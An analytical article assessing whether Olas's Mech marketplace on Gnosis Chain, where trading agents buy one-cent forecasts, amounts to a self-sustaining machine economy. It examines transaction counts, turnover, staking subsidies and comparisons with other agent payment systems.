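Since 2023, programs on Gnosis Chain have used cryptocurrency to buy forecasts from other programs and placed bets based on them, usually without a person approving each purchase. The payments are on a public ledger, so anyone can check that they happened. In October 2025, Olas (2025) reported more than 9 million agent-to-agent transactions, and Olas' *The 2021 Origin Story* (2025) put the total at 9.9 million in late December.

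*Machine Economy Rising* (Yang, 2026), an analyst note for the financial data company PitchBook, uses "machine economy" to mean markets that agents run largely without people, finding what they need, trading and creating value. Mechs and their customers clearly trade with each other, but it is harder to show that this trade creates value or would continue without the organisations that set it up.

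### How Olas counts transactions

According to Olas' *Data verification*, the agent-to-agent total combines three indexes of blockchain events. Two cover the Marketplace, on Gnosis Chain and Base, and the third covers the legacy Mechs on Gnosis Chain. The total includes requests that legacy Mechs had handled since 2023, although the October announcement placed all 9 million transactions "on the Mech Marketplace", which had then been open for only seven months.

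RNWY, which used Olas's public indexes, found about 359,000 Marketplace jobs on four blockchains. Legacy Mechs probably account for most of the difference. Olas doesn't say whether it counts a request and its delivery as one transaction or two, but counting two per job would still give the Marketplace only about 720,000.

RNWY's figures are inconsistent. It credits a single Mech on Gnosis Chain with more than 371,000 jobs, about 12,000 more than the total it gives for all Mechs. RNWY may have updated one figure without the other. The Mech's exact share is therefore unclear, but it seems to have done nearly all the work that RNWY indexed.

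### What the Mechs earn

In March 2026, Olas' home page, *Co-own AI*, listed total Mech turnover of $91,951.62 from 11,465,731 agent-to-agent transactions, or about 0.8 cents per transaction. Mechs had taken almost three years to earn this turnover, and the $13.8 million that Valory raised in February 2025 was 150 times as large.

Own Your Mind's *Olas*, an unsigned review from April 2026, gives a slightly lower turnover of $89,000, probably from older data, and concludes that the agents generate many transactions but "negligible economic value". Turnover alone can't support that conclusion, because a one-cent forecast could be worth much more than a cent to a trader, and the extra value would appear in the trader's profits.

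The busiest Mech had earned $3,713.92 from 245 clients, according to RNWY, or one cent per job and about $15 per client. Of those clients, 243 came back, a repeat rate of 99.18%, and the average client sent about 1,500 requests. Repeat use by software may only mean that nobody changed the settings, so it is weaker evidence of satisfaction than repeat business from people.

More recent activity implies similarly small sums. In the 30 days to 14 June 2026, Olas counted an average of 375 active Omenstrat agents a day and about 521,000 transactions, including bets and collected winnings as well as payments to Mechs. If every transaction had been a one-cent payment to a Mech, the Mechs would have earned about $5,210 that month. The real figure was probably closer to $1,800, because only 35% of the 2.4 million transactions that Olas (2025) reported for all its agents in the second quarter of 2025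 were between agents.

The protocol takes no share of this. Olas's home page describes a cycle in which the Marketplace charges fees and uses them to "burn", or destroy, OLAS tokens, which would make the remaining ones scarcer. But the fee was 0% in March 2026, and Olas still gave it as 0% in May, with no OLAS burned. A 5% fee on all turnover up to March would have raised only about $4,600.

### Where the money comes from

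Olas' *Omenstrat* invites people to fund a trading agent, and their money pays for its bets, gas and forecasts. The owners of market creators supply the initial liquidity. OLAS holders pay for the staking rewards indirectly, because the protocol funds these rewards with new tokens, which dilutes the existing ones.

Betting only redistributes this money, since whatever one trader wins, another trader or the market's liquidity provider loses. Olas traders as a group can therefore profit only at the expense of market creators or outside bettors. The early market creators had little commercial reason to accept such losses. Oak, who co-founded the project with Minarsch, wrote in *The Prediction Agent Economy* (2024) that these creators "don't really have a profit motive" and were more or less hard-coded to open markets on current events.

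Money could also come from outside the betting system, from people who want the forecasts themselves. Oak imagined a cheap service that would answer questions such as whether someone will enjoy a film or whether a smart contract will be hacked. In 2024, however, Oak gave staking rewards as the first main reason for running a trader and the chance of profit as the second.

### Paying agents to be active

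Olas pays the staking rewards through Proof of Active Agent. An owner deposits OLAS and places the agent's registration in a staking contract. The contract periodically checks whether the agent has done enough of a specified activity, and pays OLAS if it has. Moscatiello, Minarsch and colleagues described the scheme in *Olas Staking & Proof of Active Agent*, when Olas Predict was just over six months old.

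A trader agent qualifies for OLAS rewards by buying from Mechs. The contract checks that the agent's number of Mech requests has risen by a set amount within a set time. It doesn't check whether the agent used the forecasts or made money from them. Suppose a trader needs 50 requests to earn OLAS worth one dollar, and those requests cost 50 cents in total. The owner gains 50 cents even if every forecast is useless.

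Traders may now face a different rule. Nobody can reconfigure a staking contract after deployment, but new contracts can use other activity checks, so one would have to check the code of the contracts now in use to confirm that Mech requests still count. The scheme was still running in August 2026, when *Olas launches Pearl Connect for Claude coding agents* (Lagonsin, 2026) reported that Olas reserved its rewards for autonomous agents that reach an activity threshold.

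The DAO controls the budget. Members who lock up OLAS vote on which staking contracts to fund. For each period, the new OLAS for staking can be no more than the smallest of three amounts:

- the locked OLAS behind the votes
- the maximum reward per staker multiplied by the number of places for stakers
- the amount that the protocol's inflation limit makes available

Neither Mech fees nor trading profits enter the calculation. Own Your Mind reports that founding members and Valory received allocations totalling 42.65% of the tokens. Their share of the vote depends on how many tokens they lock, but the allocations could give the people promoting the agents considerable influence over the subsidy.

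Olas advertises staking to other blockchains as "Daily Active Users, on Demand". This may be useful to a blockchain that wants traffic, but it makes demand for Mechs harder to measure, because staking rewards may be paying for the activity.

### Returns with and without rewards

Olas calculates the return on its prediction agents in two ways. "Partial ROI" counts only the profit from prediction markets, while "final ROI" adds staking rewards at their dollar value. The costs include bets, gas and Mech fees. An agent that spent $100, got back $95 and earned OLAS worth $15 would have a partial ROI of −5% and a final ROI of 10%.

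The partial figure matters more to the question of whether this is a machine-to-machine economy, but Olas gives it less prominence. The main measure on its Olas Predict page is "Total ROI", which Olas defines to include the rewards. The explorer that Olas launched in June 2026 tracks active agents, transactions and accuracy, but not profit.

On Olas's home page, a user of Modius, an Olas investment agent, reported an annual return of about 17% from the agent and another 138% from staking. One user's returns from a different agent aren't strong evidence about the average Omenstrat owner, but staking rewards could be far lower and still exceed the Mechs' income. The 5.4 million OLAS staked across all Olas agents in March was worth about $210,000 at April's price, so an annual reward of about 10% would roughly match a year of Mech fees at the rate estimated for June.

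The final return also depends on the price of OLAS. In August 2026, CoinGecko listed the token at about five cents, 99.4% below its peak of $8.47 but almost three times its all-time low. The same trades could therefore look profitable or unprofitable depending on when the owner sold the rewards for dollars.

About a month after Polystrat launched, more than 37% of its agents were in profit, compared with roughly 7–13% of human traders, according to Insight Ghana's *AI agents prediction markets revolutionize trading*. Most of the agents weren't in profit, but the comparison is encouraging if the two groups traded over similar periods and with similar stakes.

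### Can the subsidy end?

Olas intends the rewards to start new markets. Moscatiello and colleagues expect that some groups of agents will eventually bring the DAO more than they cost it in OLAS, and that the DAO can then use the surplus to start others. There is a good case for such a subsidy, because buyers won't come until there are useful tools, which sellers won't build without buyers. The subsidised trade has also left behind a working payment system and a large public record of forecasts, both of which later customers can use.

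The Mech trade isn't yet sustainable by the whitepaper's standard. The DAO earns nothing directly from Mech sales while the fee is 0%. It could benefit if its own agents made a profit or if more people wanted to hold OLAS, but neither would show that Mechs can support themselves by selling forecasts.

Rapid growth would be a reason for patience, and Olas appeared to be growing rapidly when Olas (2025) announced Valory's funding round. Its agents were then making more than 700,000 transactions a month, with monthly growth above 30%. At that rate they would have made about 4.7 million transactions in the second quarter of 2025, but they made about half that many. During that quarter the DAO also cut the maximum OLAS it could issue over the next ten years, which left less room to use rewards to drive growth.

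Valory's cutback in May 2026 is more direct evidence. Valory blamed a "lack of demand" for its decision to stop updating Optimus and Agents.fun. Owners of both could earn staking rewards, but these evidently weren't enough to make up for the weak demand. Existing owners can keep running these agents and Polystrat, but their rewards will end when the staking contracts run out of funds. If any Polystrat agents keep trading after that, it will show that some owners find the service worthwhile without a subsidy. If they stop, the reason could instead be further changes at Polymarket. Omenstrat, the main known customer for Mechs, can't be tested this way soon because Valory is adding more rewards for it.

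### Independent buyers and sellers

The owners of trading agents are real customers in one sense, since they risk their own money. But they don't shop around much, because each names a preferred Mech at setup. Valory wrote the trading software, and Olas labels both types of trader "Valory trader" in its Olas Predict statistics. There may also be fewer owners than agents, because Pearl has let one person run an unlimited number of agents since early 2026, according to Olas (2026).

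Less is known about the sellers. Neither Olas's data page nor RNWY's analysis names the operator of the busiest Mech. If Valory runs it, the largest seller and the software that buys from it come from the same company, and much of the trade resembles internal billing. The case for calling this a machine-to-machine economy would be considerably stronger if the operator were independent. Tracing payments to and from the owner's public wallet address might show who runs the Mech.

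The stable price is weak evidence that competition is limited. A request cost one cent in 2023 and still costs about one cent on Gnosis Chain, even though Olas has changed the models and tools behind the forecasts. If there were many independent sellers, some would probably undercut that price and others would probably charge more for better forecasts.

### Customers beyond the trading agents

Eolas, an agent on the social network X, shows what outside demand might look like. When someone mentions it in a post, it buys a forecast from a Mech and replies. Olas reports that Mechs fulfilled all 57 paid requests made through Eolas. At the usual price of one cent each, those requests would have brought in 57 cents.

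Pearl Connect could reach more people. Olas launched it in August 2026 as a beta for users of Anthropic's Claude Code and Claude Desktop. It gives the user's coding agent a wallet on Gnosis Chain or Polygon, which the agent can use to hire a Mech and prepare a bet on Omen or Polymarket. Lagonsin reports that these agents can't currently earn OLAS rewards. A user who pays for a forecast through Pearl Connect therefore presumably wants the forecast itself, which would make these purchases much better evidence of demand than Omenstrat's.

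Pearl Connect faces two obstacles. Its users already have a capable AI model that can research a question, so a Mech has to offer something better or more convenient. Olas also warns that malicious text could trick the agent into unintended actions and that users could lose funds. Because Pearl Connect works under a person's direction and doesn't trade on its own, heavy use would show that people will buy from Mechs through an AI assistant, but it would be weaker evidence that machines can run a market by themselves.

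### Other agent markets

Virtuals, another system where agents hire each other, has recorded more than 3 million jobs on Base, according to RNWY. That is more than eight times RNWY's count for the Mech Marketplace, but fewer than Olas's total including legacy Mechs. RNWY also says Virtuals jobs generally cost more and cover a wider range of work, including media and analytics.

Far more money moves through x402 than through Mechs. Splunk's *The Agent Economy* cites figures from Coinbase, which developed the standard, showing that 590,000 buyers made more than 169 million payments to 100,000 sellers in the first year. About 75 million transactions in a 30-day period totalled $24 million, an average of 32 cents each. By 17 August the average had fallen to just under four cents, and payments on four blockchains that day totalled about $368,000 (Cryptopolitan, 2026). That was four times what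 Mechs had earned in total up to March.

These numbers show that Mechs now handle a tiny part of the market for automated small payments, even though they started about two years before x402. The numbers don't prove that x402 supports a machine economy either. Any website can adopt x402 as a payment method, and a payment doesn't show whether an agent or a programmer chose the seller.

*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by researchers at Google DeepMind, uses a broader definition that Mechs easily meet. It defines a "sandbox economy" as a set of linked digital markets where AI agents transact with one another. It distinguishes economies that people design from those that emerge as agents come into wide use, and "permeable" economies, which interact with the human economy, from "impermeable" ones, which are sealed off from it.

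Olas Predict is a designed economy, because Olas and Gnosis planned the agents' roles and the DAO pays for the activity it wants. It is also permeable to the wider economy, since owners can put money in and take winnings out, and Mechs depend on commercial AI models. The Marketplace would begin to look more like an emergent economy if coding agents started to hire Mechs in large numbers without rewards.

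Tomašev and colleagues worry that a crash in a large, permeable agent economy could spread to the human one. Mechs have had less than $100,000 of turnover in almost three years, so they pose little danger of that. So far the disruption has come from outside the Mech economy, as with Polymarket's wallet change. Tomašev and colleagues suggest a separate currency for agents might provide some protection, but OLAS trades on open markets, so a fall in its price immediately makes running an agent less rewarding.
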